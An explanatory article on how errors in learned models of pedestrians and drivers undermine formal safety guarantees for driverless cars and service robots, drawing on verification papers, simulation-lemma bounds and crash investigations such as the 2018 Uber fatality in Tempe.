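# How errors in learned human models affect formal safety guarantees

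## What does a safety proof say when it contains a model of a person?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers routinely use it when designing integrated circuits, and they also use it to find bugs in software. Researchers have been extending it to machines that work around people, such as driverless cars, drones and robot arms. Unlike a proof about a circuit, a proof about such a machine needs a description of how people behave.

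The human model is the part of the verified model that specifies what a person may do, or how likely each action is. A learned human model is one whose parameters or structure come from recorded behaviour or stated preferences. The proof's result is a guarantee, a statement that a safety property holds, or fails with at most a stated probability, under listed assumptions. No human model matches people exactly, so the value of a guarantee depends on which parts of the model are wrong and how much the proof relies on them.

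### A conditional claim

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to a verification problem: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ to be proved. The verification tool returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. Seshia writes the question as whether S ∥ E satisfies Φ, where ∥ means that the system and environment run together. People are part of the environment, so E has to model them. When verifying a device driver, engineers can let E include more behaviour than could ever occur, but in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

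Take a driverless car approaching a pedestrian who stands at the kerb and may step out. S is the car with its software and brakes, E contains the road and the pedestrian, and Φ is the requirement that the car never touches a person while it is moving. Let H be the set of behaviours that the human model allows. The proved claim is then:

for every behaviour h in H, S ∥ h satisfies Φ.

The proof establishes that the moving car will not touch the pedestrian if she behaves in one of the ways the model allows. If she does something outside H, the claim is still true, but it does not apply to her. Verification researchers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an overview of the field, counts it as an advantage that the makers of a formal model must write down their assumptions about the human, which makes the limits of the guarantee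 visible.

A real case close to the example occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old crossed rapidly from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car was moving at less than 6 mph on contact, and that its peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison also relies on a human model, in this case of a hypothetical driver. Cameras can record the car's speed, but the accuracy of the 14 mph estimate depends on the model.

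### Three kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour in a set, without assigning probabilities. The usual tool is the reachable set, which contains all the positions or states that a person or machine could be in by a given time under the model. If the model caps a pedestrian's speed at 2 metres per second, her reachable set after t seconds is a disc with a radius of 2t metres. Suppose a car is travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 2.6 metres. The proof therefore holds when the car passes anyone standing 3 metres from its path. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 5.2 metres in the same time, but the guarantee does not apply to her because her speed is outside the set of behaviours the model allows.

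Raising the cap to 4 metres per second brings the child back within H, but a pedestrian one metre from the car's path would then force the car below one mile per hour. Such caution is the usual complaint against worst-case models of people. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) shows a case in which a robot planning against everything a person could do had to leave the area altogether. Worst-case methods can also treat the encounter as a game in which the person tries to cause a collision and the machine tries to prevent one. This is less cautious because the machine may take evasive action, but as Bajcsy notes, it still treats an ordinary pedestrian as a determined adversary. In return, the designer gets a guarantee that applies to each individual the car meets, provided that person stays within H.

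A probabilistic guarantee replaces the set with a known distribution P over behaviours and bounds the chance of failure:

Pr(S ∥ h violates Φ) ≤ λ, with h drawn from P.

The standard model here is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. An MDP can include both chance and open choices. For example, the car might choose whether to brake, while the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1. When some choices are left open, the bound must hold for every way of making them, so the probabilistic guarantee is still partly worst-case.

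The bound λ applies to the average failure probability over people drawn from P, so it does not limit the risk to any particular person. An average of one in a thousand could mean that every pedestrian faces that small risk, or that the car is certain to hit one pedestrian in a thousand and poses no risk to the rest. If P is wrong, the proof still holds for people drawn from P, but the bound may not hold for the people the car actually meets.

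A statistical guarantee starts from a sample instead of a known distribution. If a car gets through 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, its makers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such samples. The guarantee applies only if the next person comes from the same population as the sample, and even then it can be wrong because the sample was lucky. Conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set a region around the next prediction, gives guarantees of this kind.

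Much of this sampling happens in simulation because, as Corso, Moss and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, such systems are often too complex for formal verification and real-world testing can be too dangerous. But a human model generates the simulated pedestrian's behavior. Three thousand simulated encounters without a failure therefore bound the failure rate only against that model, and a million encounters would have the same limitation.

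### Two ways for the model to be wrong

Estimation error comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. If one pedestrian in ten steps out in front of the car, an engineer who watches 50 pedestrians could easily estimate the rate at anywhere from 2% to 18%. After 5,000 pedestrians, the plausible range narrows to roughly 9% to 11%. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, and standard statistical methods can bound it.

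Misspecification is error that remains even with unlimited data, because no setting of the model's parameters matches real behaviour. Suppose that a fifth of pedestrians are looking at their phones and step out 30% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. The overall rate is again 10%. A model with a single number for everybody will settle on 10% however many people the engineer records. That is a third of the true rate for phone users and twice the true rate for the others. The average is still right for the original mix of people, so testing on more data of the same kind may not reveal the error. The bound fails where the mix is different, such as outside a school or a bar.

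A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what a missing category can look like. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that on 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators quoted by Fortune (2019) said the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Perception also failed, so the crash is not purely a case of a wrong human model, but more recordings of people on crosswalks would not have added mid-block crossing to the design.

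### From written rules to fitted models

In early verification work, experts wrote the human models. An analyst might write that a pedestrian walks at up to a certain speed, or waits if a car is close. Such a model is short, anyone can inspect it, and it can include rare behaviour that no data set contains, but it captures little of the variation between people. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues that robots of a given type are much alike, whereas there is no model of a "typical" human, and even finding the right parameters to describe how people differ seems nearly impossible. Large recordings of walking and driving offered a way round that difficulty.

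One way to use such recordings is to infer what the person wants. A reward function is a numerical score that a person is assumed to be trying, perhaps imperfectly, to make large; for a pedestrian it might combine time saved with distance from cars. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to the score. In the version that Bajcsy derives, the designer lists features f of a trajectory ξ, the method fits a weight w to each, and the probability of a trajectory is

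P(ξ) ∝ exp(w · f(ξ)).

People who follow this rule are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better actions more often. The fitting procedure adjusts w until the model's average features equal those in the recordings. The model therefore matches people only on the features the designer listed. Seshia and colleagues similarly say that accuracy depends on the expressiveness of the hand-coded features and on the amount and quality of the data. Too little data produces estimation error. A missing feature produces misspecification, so the model still depends on an expert's judgement about which features to include.

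Bajcsy sorts predictive human models into four families, each with its own weakness.

| Family | How it predicts the pedestrian | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Everywhere she could physically get to | Efficiency; the machine becomes over-cautious |
| Physics-based | She keeps her present velocity or acceleration | Goals, cooperation and longer-term reasoning |
| Pattern-based | A neural network or similar function, fitted to past trajectories | Reliability on unfamiliar inputs and rare events; needs much data |
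| Planning-based | She roughly maximises a reward function | Robustness to a badly chosen reward function |

Some driver models still rely on structure specified by experts. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) builds a driver model from known cognitive mechanisms, including how people perceive looming objects and how they accumulate evidence before acting. Waymo (2026) uses ReD, a model from this line of work, as a benchmark for its cars' ability to avoid crashes. If the mechanisms are right, there is reason to expect such a model to behave sensibly where data are scarce.

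### A learned walker in a model checker

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) is an early example of applying a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability of an event over all the states of a model, to a learned model of human behaviour. The researchers took an existing model of a person walking down a sidewalk who follows a path, avoids obstacles and picks up litter. For each task, a table gives a value to turning left, going straight or turning right, based on the distance and angle of the nearest relevant object. The model combines the values from the three tasks using weights, which inverse reinforcement learning can supply. A softmax function, much like the Boltzmann rule above, turns the totals into probabilities, with a "temperature" that sets how erratic the walker is. The result is an MDP, which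 the researchers checked with the model checker PRISM.

Their MDP has open choices because the tables do not settle every case. When two obstacles are equally far away, nothing in the model determines which one the walker reacts to. In one worked example, the values for left, straight and right are 0.53, 0.66 and 0.30 if the walker reacts to one obstacle, and 0.53, 0.93 and 0.42 if it reacts to the other. At a temperature of 0.5, the walker goes straight with probability 44% in the first case and 55% in the second. Junges and colleagues kept both possibilities and computed the minimum and maximum probability of reaching the far side. The two differed significantly unless the walker was very erratic.

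On a 20 by 20 grid, most simulated walkers needed more than 30 steps to reach the goal. They wandered because the model rewarded them for reaching waypoints along the path but did not penalize walking in circles. Many walkers also had a substantial chance of leaving the grid, since the tables contained no information about its edge. More recordings would not have fixed either fault. The tables also contained some unexpected outliers, which may have been estimation error. The checker worked as intended, and the researchers found the flaws by reading its output. Verification is useful for finding such flaws in a human model, but this is a different use from certifying that a robot is safe.

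They then added a robot, which turned the MDP into a two-player game. Even on an 8 by 8 grid, the game had 16 million states and took about twenty hours to build. The robot's plan depended on how a walker responds to a moving robot. The team had no suitable data on this, so they tried two assumptions: that the walker ignored the robot, and that she treated it as a stationary obstacle. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) has the same gap a decade later. Its statistical safety method can in theory account for the robot's actions, but its human model comes from recordings of pedestrians with no robot among them.

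## How do real people differ from the models fitted to them?

The faults in the litter-collecting walker were easy to spot because people don't normally walk in circles on a sidewalk, but a model fitted to real traffic can have good statistics and still be faulty. Researchers usually find these faults by putting the model into a recorded situation and comparing its behaviour with what the person did. A model can lack an action that people take, or assume the wrong motives or too little memory. It can average over people who differ from one another, or hold constant something that changes with fatigue or attention. Most of these faults are misspecification, so a longer recording of the same kind does not remove them.

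### Missing actions

Many models of a pedestrian at the kerb contain a single decision, whether to cross, but real pedestrians keep deciding after they step off. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier models or families of models against ten crossing behaviours from empirical studies, including turning back to the kerb, breaking into a run and stepping backwards away from a car. Only the walker built into the driving simulator CARLA could abandon a crossing, and only one forecasting model included running or stepping back.

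A retreat matters because a car may plan to pass behind a pedestrian who has just cleared its lane. The effect on a guarantee depends on the kind of proof. The worst-case pedestrian of the previous section moves at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, which covers a step backwards at the speed Wang and colleagues use. It does not cover their running pace of 3 metres per second, at which a pedestrian travels 3.9 metres in the 1.3 seconds the car needs to stop. These speeds are settings in their model, not new measurements. An MDP with only "go" and "don't go" includes neither stepping back nor running. It gives a retreat zero probability, so retreats add nothing to the computed risk however often they happen.

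A model flexible enough to represent a pedestrian turning back may still never learn that behavior. If one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back, a recording of 10,000 crossings has a 37% chance of containing no example. This is estimation error, but reducing it for rare actions can take an impractical amount of data.

Wang and colleagues tried to work around the shortage by simulating a pedestrian that learns how to cross by trial and error. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses between stopping, walking, running and stepping back. It sees at most two approaching cars per lane and judges their distance imperfectly. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for a collision, with small penalties for time and effort. In 6,000 simulated crossings and a set of controlled tests, its behaviour generally shifted in the same direction as people's. For example, it hesitated more in dense traffic.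 But the comparison mostly covered the direction of these shifts rather than their size, so an engineer cannot use the model to get the probability that a pedestrian will turn back.

### Wrong motives and too little memory

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a reward-function driver model. They rebuilt it from a car controller that Sadigh, Seshia, Sastry and two colleagues published in 2018. The reward function rewards holding a preferred speed, keeping to the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning sets the weight of each term.

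Researchers took 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways and tried to fit separate weights to each one. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases, apparently because the weights that best explained the recorded driving implied that the driver disliked his own preferred speed. The researchers then put each of the other 3,279 modelled drivers in the scene its weights came from, with perfect knowledge of what the surrounding vehicles would do. The human drivers had all changed lane safely, but the modelled drivers changed lane in only 40.2% of cases. They hit another vehicle in 26.7%, stayed behind the vehicle in front in 18.1% and left the road in 15.0%. Those that did change lane left an average gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the human drivers.

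Many of the collisions happened because the model was fitted with a poor set of features. It represents the wish to avoid a collision as a penalty zone of fixed size around each vehicle, but people changing lanes in traffic often enter such zones. The fitting procedure cannot alter the zone's shape, so it can match this behaviour only by giving little weight to avoiding collisions. The modelled driver then has no reason to change lanes into another penalty zone, so it stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle ahead.

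Siebinga and colleagues expect more data to help only slightly, because the problem is the features. They recommend replacing distance with measures such as time to collision, which human-factors research supports. Their test also disadvantaged the model, because each set of weights was learned from a single lane change and the modelled driver planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too short a time for overtaking a truck to be worthwhile. The result is therefore strong evidence against this reward function but weaker evidence against inverse reinforcement learning in general.

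People also misjudge risk in consistent ways. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which pedestrians stepped out more often in front of faster cars, even when the arrival time was the same. The faster cars were farther away, so people are probably judging partly by distance. Someone who wanted only to cross quickly and safely would decide by the time remaining before the car arrives. A model that assumes pedestrians do this, and judge the time correctly, will predict too few crossings in front of fast cars, where a collision does the most harm.

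Building human limits on vision and movement into a model can make it behave more like real people. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) compares several models with recorded encounters between a driver and a pedestrian. The version with both kinds of limits had the smallest position errors. It also reproduced cases in which the car went first and cases in which the pedestrian went first, both with and without the car yielding. A model trained only to imitate recorded drivers failed when the pedestrian went first. In one such case, its car drove past the crossing and then stopped.

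Memory is a particular problem for an MDP, in which the next step depends only on the present state. People who have waited a long time at the kerb accept gaps in traffic that they refused earlier. If the state records only positions and speeds, a pedestrian who has waited thirty seconds looks the same as one who has just arrived, and the model gives both the same probability of stepping out. An engineer can fix this by adding waiting time to the state, but tracking sixty possible waiting times can make the model up to sixty times larger.

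### One average for different people

Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, surveyed 200 driver models and observed that drivers vary widely in skill, preferences and style. They treat estimating an individual's traits, including fatigue and distraction, as a separate modelling task. A model that skips this task uses the same settings for every driver.

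Pooling data from different places causes a similar problem. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained three predictors on combined recordings from two American highways, US101 and the more congested I80. They measured how often drivers closing in on the vehicle ahead moved to a faster lane, using time windows of one to five seconds. These lane changes became more common over longer windows on US101 but stayed steady on I80, perhaps because drivers there had little room to move. One predictor gave the US101 drivers the steady pattern of I80. Verifying a car for US101 with that predictor would check it against the habits of I80 drivers.

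Fitting a separate model to each group can help, but it increases estimation error. Splitting a data set into four equal groups doubles the error within each. Someone also has to know which groups to separate, and the car has to recognise which group a stranger belongs to. Even fitting a model to each individual doesn't fix other faults. Siebinga and colleagues did this for every driver, and features missing from the models still caused crashes.

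### Fatigue and human error in a verified mission

The clearest comparison between a verified probability and an observed one is in *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, by Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi of the Politecnico di Milano. The paper analyses missions in which a hospital robot leads patients to a waiting room, fetches medical kits and carries tools for doctors. A mission succeeds if the robot completes every service before a deadline.

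Each person in the model has a fatigue level that rises while they walk and falls while they stand, at rates drawn from normal distributions. People may also ignore an instruction or stop for reasons of their own. When someone becomes too tired, the controller tells them to rest, which delays the mission. The statistical model checker Uppaal simulates the mission repeatedly until it can estimate the probability of success to within 5 percentage points.

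In the first version of the human model, people could only stand or walk. The researchers then ran one mission thousands of times in a simulator where people also ran, sat, carried loads and stood in uncomfortable rooms. They gave 5,407 of the resulting records to an algorithm that builds a new model. It found, for example, that fatigue falls along the same type of curve when people sit as when they stand, but a statistical test showed that the recovery rates differed, so the algorithm added a new state. The finished model had five times as many states as the original. The researchers recomputed the success probabilities and compared them with 500 runs of five other missions. The table gives the results for each mission's longest deadline.

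| Mission | Computed with first model (±5) | Computed with learned model (±5) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, one patient, 600 seconds | 95.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| One doctor, one patient, 580 seconds | 95.0% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Two doctors, two patients, 1,500 seconds | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Two robots, three people, one doctor gets the kit first, 1,200 seconds | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
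| The same, but the other doctor gets it first | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

The first model was too optimistic in every case, by between 6 and 21 percentage points, and every observed rate lay below its stated range. Its margin of 5 points covered only the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations, not the possibility that people would do things the model left out. The learned model came within 6 points of the observed rate each time. Three observed rates still fell just outside its range, but with about 100 runs per mission, those rates were uncertain by roughly 8 points, so chance could explain the misses.

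In three missions a real robot worked with simulated people, and the other two were entirely simulated, so no hospital patients took part. A human user chose the simulated people's actions, and their fatigue signals came from physical trials. The researchers also kept conditions comparable between the training and test runs. The study therefore gives a good measure of how much a verified result can change when missing actions are added to the human model, but weaker evidence about whether 79% would be right on a real ward.

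The runs also show how averages can misrepresent individuals. In the mission with two doctors and two patients, the patients' fatigue peaked at 29% and 62% of the maximum, and the doctors' at 5% and 2%. The mean of the four peaks is 24%, which is far too high for the doctors and far too low for the second patient.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Human Errors on Interactive Service Robotic Scenarios*, Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues extended the same approach to mistakes. They adapted a list of human errors from research on human-computer interaction and let a designer give each person a profile, such as "inexperienced" or "inattentive", which sets how likely each error is. The designer can then find out which mistakes would most damage a mission and change the plan. But because the designer chooses the likelihoods, the computed probability of success is only as accurate as those choices.

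### Wrong predictions on public roads

Driverless cars have also mispredicted road users in traffic. The cases below show the same kinds of error with real consequences, although none involved a formal proof.

The NTSB report on the 2018 death in Tempe gives a timeline of the Uber car's predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its type and its past positions, but whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. Elaine Herzberg was walking across the road, pushing a bicycle. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the software classified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had classified her as a vehicle driving along the next lane. At 2.6 seconds, it classified her as a stationary bicycle, and a tenth of a second later as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in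 the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The delay was decisive because a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left ample room to stop, but by 1.2 seconds the car could no longer stop in time within the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. At 3.9 seconds, the car was about 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and needed about 29 metres to stop at that limit.

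According to the NTSB, the software assigned jaywalkers no goal, but if it kept recognising them as pedestrians, it could still predict from their speed that they would cross. It never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The city later counted 66 people on foot along that stretch in a single day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

The design also relied on a second human model, an attentive operator. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The car's two main defences failed together because each depended on a person behaving as the designers expected.

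More recently, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) followed a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between an empty robotaxi and a passenger car, in which nobody was hurt. When a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox vehicle travelling above 40 mph could make what Zoox called an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. The vehicle might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to react in time. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles and had replaced it by 17 April. Creeping forward and stopping is ordinary driving, so the software probably underestimated the chance of a familiar action. A probabilistic proof that used the same predictions would have contained the same error.

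Cruise recalled the software on 300 driverless systems because it could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* states that Cruise updated the software on 25 March 2023 and records no further collisions from the same fault.

### Why average error says little about safety

Developers usually judge a predictor by its average error, the typical distance between people's predicted and actual positions. A common version is the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large misses because it squares the distances before averaging them.

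Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are standing at the kerb, and one of them steps out and moves 3 metres. A model that predicts everyone will stand still has an average error of 3 millimetres and an RMSE of 9 centimetres. A model that predicts the step into the road but places everyone 20 centimetres from their true position scores 20 centimetres on both measures. The first model scores better on both, even though it misses the only dangerous event. Siebinga and colleagues make a similar point about driving, where a predicted path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a small distance sideways from the path the driver took.

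Real predictors show the same pattern. Srinivasan and colleagues compared three, and a neural network had the lowest RMSE at every horizon from one to five seconds. At five seconds its error was 4.5 metres, against 5.6 and 6.2 for the others. Drivers near a merging vehicle commonly change lanes as a courtesy, and whether they do determines whether it has room. Yet on both highways the neural network predicted the fewest of these lane changes.

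The researchers also report that US101 drivers changed lanes significantly more often when a conflict was developing five seconds ahead, and that no predictor reproduced this. The evidence is thin because this was the only significant result among ten comparisons (p = 0.037), and ten independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The finding that the network makes too few lane changes does not depend on this test.

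Some predictors produce several possible futures, and developers often score only the one closest to what happened. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) cites Dendorfer's objection that this scoring ignores any unrealistic futures the predictor also produced. A car has to plan before the outcome is known, so unrealistic predictions can still make it brake or swerve.

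Comparing whole patterns of behaviour does not solve the problem either. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built eight driver models for a simulated highway. Three follow traffic rules fitted to the German motorway recordings, three are neural networks trained on those recordings, and two accelerate and steer at random. The researchers measured how far each model's speeds, accelerations, gaps and relative speeds differed from those of real drivers. In the table below, zero would be a perfect match.

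| Driver model | Crash rate | Average difference from human data |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: Gipps | 0.00% | 0.23 |
| Rules: Krauß | 0.00% | 0.29 |
| Rules: Intelligent Driver Model | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Neural network: simple | 63.13% | 0.03 |
| Neural network: mixture of outcomes | 49.35% | 0.10 |
| Neural network: attention-based | 44.60% | 0.15 |
| Random | 90.75% | 0.05 |
| Random, with stronger steering | 98.17% | 0.06 |

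By this measure, cars moving at random resemble people more closely than any of the rule-based models, although nearly all of the random cars crash. The measure compares one quantity at a time, but a normal speed and a normal gap can still cause a collision if they occur together at the wrong moment. Other measures in the study ranked the models differently, and Jiang and colleagues found that scores also depended on how they represented the trajectories. The neural networks probably crash so often because small errors accumulate. Each error takes the car a little further from the situations in the recordings, which is likely to make the next prediction worse.

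Neither the neural networks nor the rule-based drivers would make a good human model for a proof. The neural networks crash about half the time, so a car verified against them might drive too cautiously to be useful. The rule-based drivers almost never make a serious mistake, so a guarantee based on them would not cover the mistakes that real drivers make.

A better test directly checks the behaviour that safety depends on. Siebinga and colleagues propose checking first whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the person, and then whether it keeps similar safety margins. The acceptable difference depends on the controller that will use the model. Even this test needs a lot of data when the action is rare. To estimate an action's rate to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, an engineer needs to observe it roughly 100 times. If one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back, the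 engineer must record about a million crossings.

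## How far can a small error in the human model move a verified result?

Every fitted probability is slightly wrong, and a model checker uses it many times. If each step of the model lasts a tenth of a second, a pedestrian who waits at the kerb for ten seconds decides 100 times whether to step out. A simple bound limits how far a small error in each step can change the probability of failure over the whole encounter, and it cannot be improved without further assumptions. The bound works well for common failures over short periods but is nearly useless for rare ones.

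### The bound and its proof

The total variation distance between the model and reality is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its real probability. If a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.001 in the model and 0.002 in reality, the distance is 0.001. Suppose the car's controller is fixed and the distance for the next time step is at most ε in every state. Then the model's probability of failure within H time steps differs from the true probability by at most Hε.

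The proof follows the probability that the two have in common. In the example, both pedestrians step out with probability at least 0.001 and stay put with probability at least 0.998, so they share 0.999, which is 1 − ε. Now start the model and the real encounter in the same state. After one step they share at least 1 − ε. The next step keeps at least 1 − ε of that shared part, so at least (1 − ε)² remains after two steps and (1 − ε)^H after H steps. Treat failure as permanent, so that failing within H steps means being in a failed state at step H. The two failure probabilities can differ only in the part that is not shared:

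|p_model − p_true| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

The last inequality holds because the chance that at least one of H events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If the model leaves some of the car's choices open, the bound holds for every way of making them, including the worst.

Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas, after a lemma that Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted to show that a machine can learn good behaviour from a manageable number of trials, and their bound was much looser than the one above. Suppose a model has 100 states and known payoffs between 0 and 1, and the average payoff over 100 steps must be right to within 0.1. Their proof requires every transition probability to be accurate to better than one in a trillion. An accuracy of 0.00002 is enough for the argument above, which follows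 Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states the bound in the same form, as the smaller of 1 and Hε.

The table shows the probability that the pedestrian steps out at some point when the fitted chance is 0.001 per step and the true chance is 0.002.

| Steps | Model | Truth | Difference (points) | Hε (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
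| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | no limit |

Over 100 steps the bound is close to the real difference, but over 1,000 steps it no longer rules out any difference. The sharper expression, 1 − (1 − ε)^H, gives 63 points at 1,000 steps. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows that some systems reach that value exactly, so no proof can give a tighter bound from the same information. One example is a model in which the pedestrian never steps out, when the true chance is 0.001 per step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from a similar result that improvement has to come from how the model learns, not from tighter analysis.

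The condition "in every state" is hard to meet because a guarantee about one person requires the model's probabilities for what that person will do next to be within ε of the true ones, given everything that has happened so far. For example, suppose a model assumes that every pedestrian steps out at the average rate of 10% per time step. For a pedestrian on her phone, who steps out 30% of the time, ε is 0.2. Over five time steps, the model predicts a 41% chance that she steps out, but the true chance is 83%.

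Data alone cannot establish ε for situations that nobody recorded. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026), which deals with robots trained in simulation, notes that each observation reveals the model's error only at the point sampled. To bound the error elsewhere, its method uses a limit on how quickly the error can change between neighbouring situations. That limit must come from a source other than the data, and a wrong limit caused some failures in the experiments. A robot's equations of motion can provide the limit, but no such equations describe how quickly a pedestrian's intentions can change.

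### From a probability to a verdict

Engineers often want a yes or no rather than a number. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses requirements such as "with probability at least 99%, the car stays clear of people until it has stopped". If the computed probability is 99.001%, a tiny error in the human model can change the answer from yes to no.

D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen (2012), in *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, account for model error by shifting the requirement's thresholds. They build a strengthened version of the requirement, which is harder to meet by the size of the possible error, and a relaxed version, which is easier by the same amount. If the model satisfies the strengthened version, the real system satisfies the original requirement. If the model fails even the relaxed version, the real system fails the original requirement. If the model satisfies only the relaxed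 version, the check is inconclusive.

In the pedestrian example, the model gives 9.5% over 100 steps, and this figure could be off by up to 10 points. The requirement "below 20%" is strengthened to "below 10%", which the model meets. The requirement "below 15%" is strengthened to "below 5%", which the model fails, although it meets the relaxed version, "below 25%". The engineer should therefore accept the first requirement and leave the second undecided. The true figure is 18.1%, which meets the first requirement but not the second.

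Requirements can also contain other requirements, as in "the car will probably reach a place from which a collision is unlikely". A small error could then change which places count as safe. D'Innocenzo and colleagues therefore insist that every inner requirement be either clearly met or clearly not met in every state.

Their own formula for the size of the error differs from Hε and can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It also uses a looser notion of closeness, and Spork and colleagues give an example of two states that count as close under it but behave completely differently. Moving the thresholds works just as well with total variation distance, which avoids both problems.

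### Why the bound is weak for rare failures

The bound adds the same number of percentage points whether the computed failure probability is 30% or one in a million. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the true failure probability could be 63% even when the computed one is one in a million.

To keep Hε below one in a million over 1,000 steps, ε has to be below one in a billion. If an action never occurs in n independent observations, an engineer can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that an unmodelled action is rare enough therefore takes about three billion observations without it. At ten observations a second, that is nine and a half years of watching people in a single state of the model, and the model may have thousands of states.

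The figure of three billion observations is for an action that never occurs, which is the easiest case. If people take an action 10% of the time, estimating that probability to within one in a billion would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ observations, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

The engineer could skip the human model and test the whole car. Three million encounters without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. At 1,000 steps each, that is also three billion steps, so under this bound using a human model doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. Recording pedestrians is still safer than driving an unproven car past them, and one set of recordings can serve several cars.

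Relative error suits rare failures better. If every probability in the model is within a factor of 1 + Δ of the truth, the probability of any sequence of H steps is within a factor of about (1 + Δ)^H. Kearns and Singh use this step in their proof, after setting aside the transitions with very small probabilities. If Δ is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, a failure probability computed as one in a million is actually at most about 1.1 in a million. If a collision depends on just one rare action and the rest of the model is accurate, even an error of a fifth in that action's probability changes the result by only about a fifth. But that accuracy requires seeing the action roughly 100 times, which would take 100 billion observations if its probability is one in a billion.

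### An action with probability zero

Relative error has no finite value when the model gives probability zero to something people do. If a collision requires the pedestrian to step out and the model's pedestrian never does, the computed risk is zero over any number of time steps. If the true chance is 0.001 per time step, the pedestrian steps out in 9.5% of encounters lasting 100 time steps and in 63% of those lasting 1,000. The checker gives no warning because it never examines what follows an action the model excludes.

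A model fitted by counting assigns zero probability to every action missing from the recorded data, and rare actions are often missing. Bayesian updating cannot correct a zero afterwards, because it multiplies the old probability by the weight of the new evidence.

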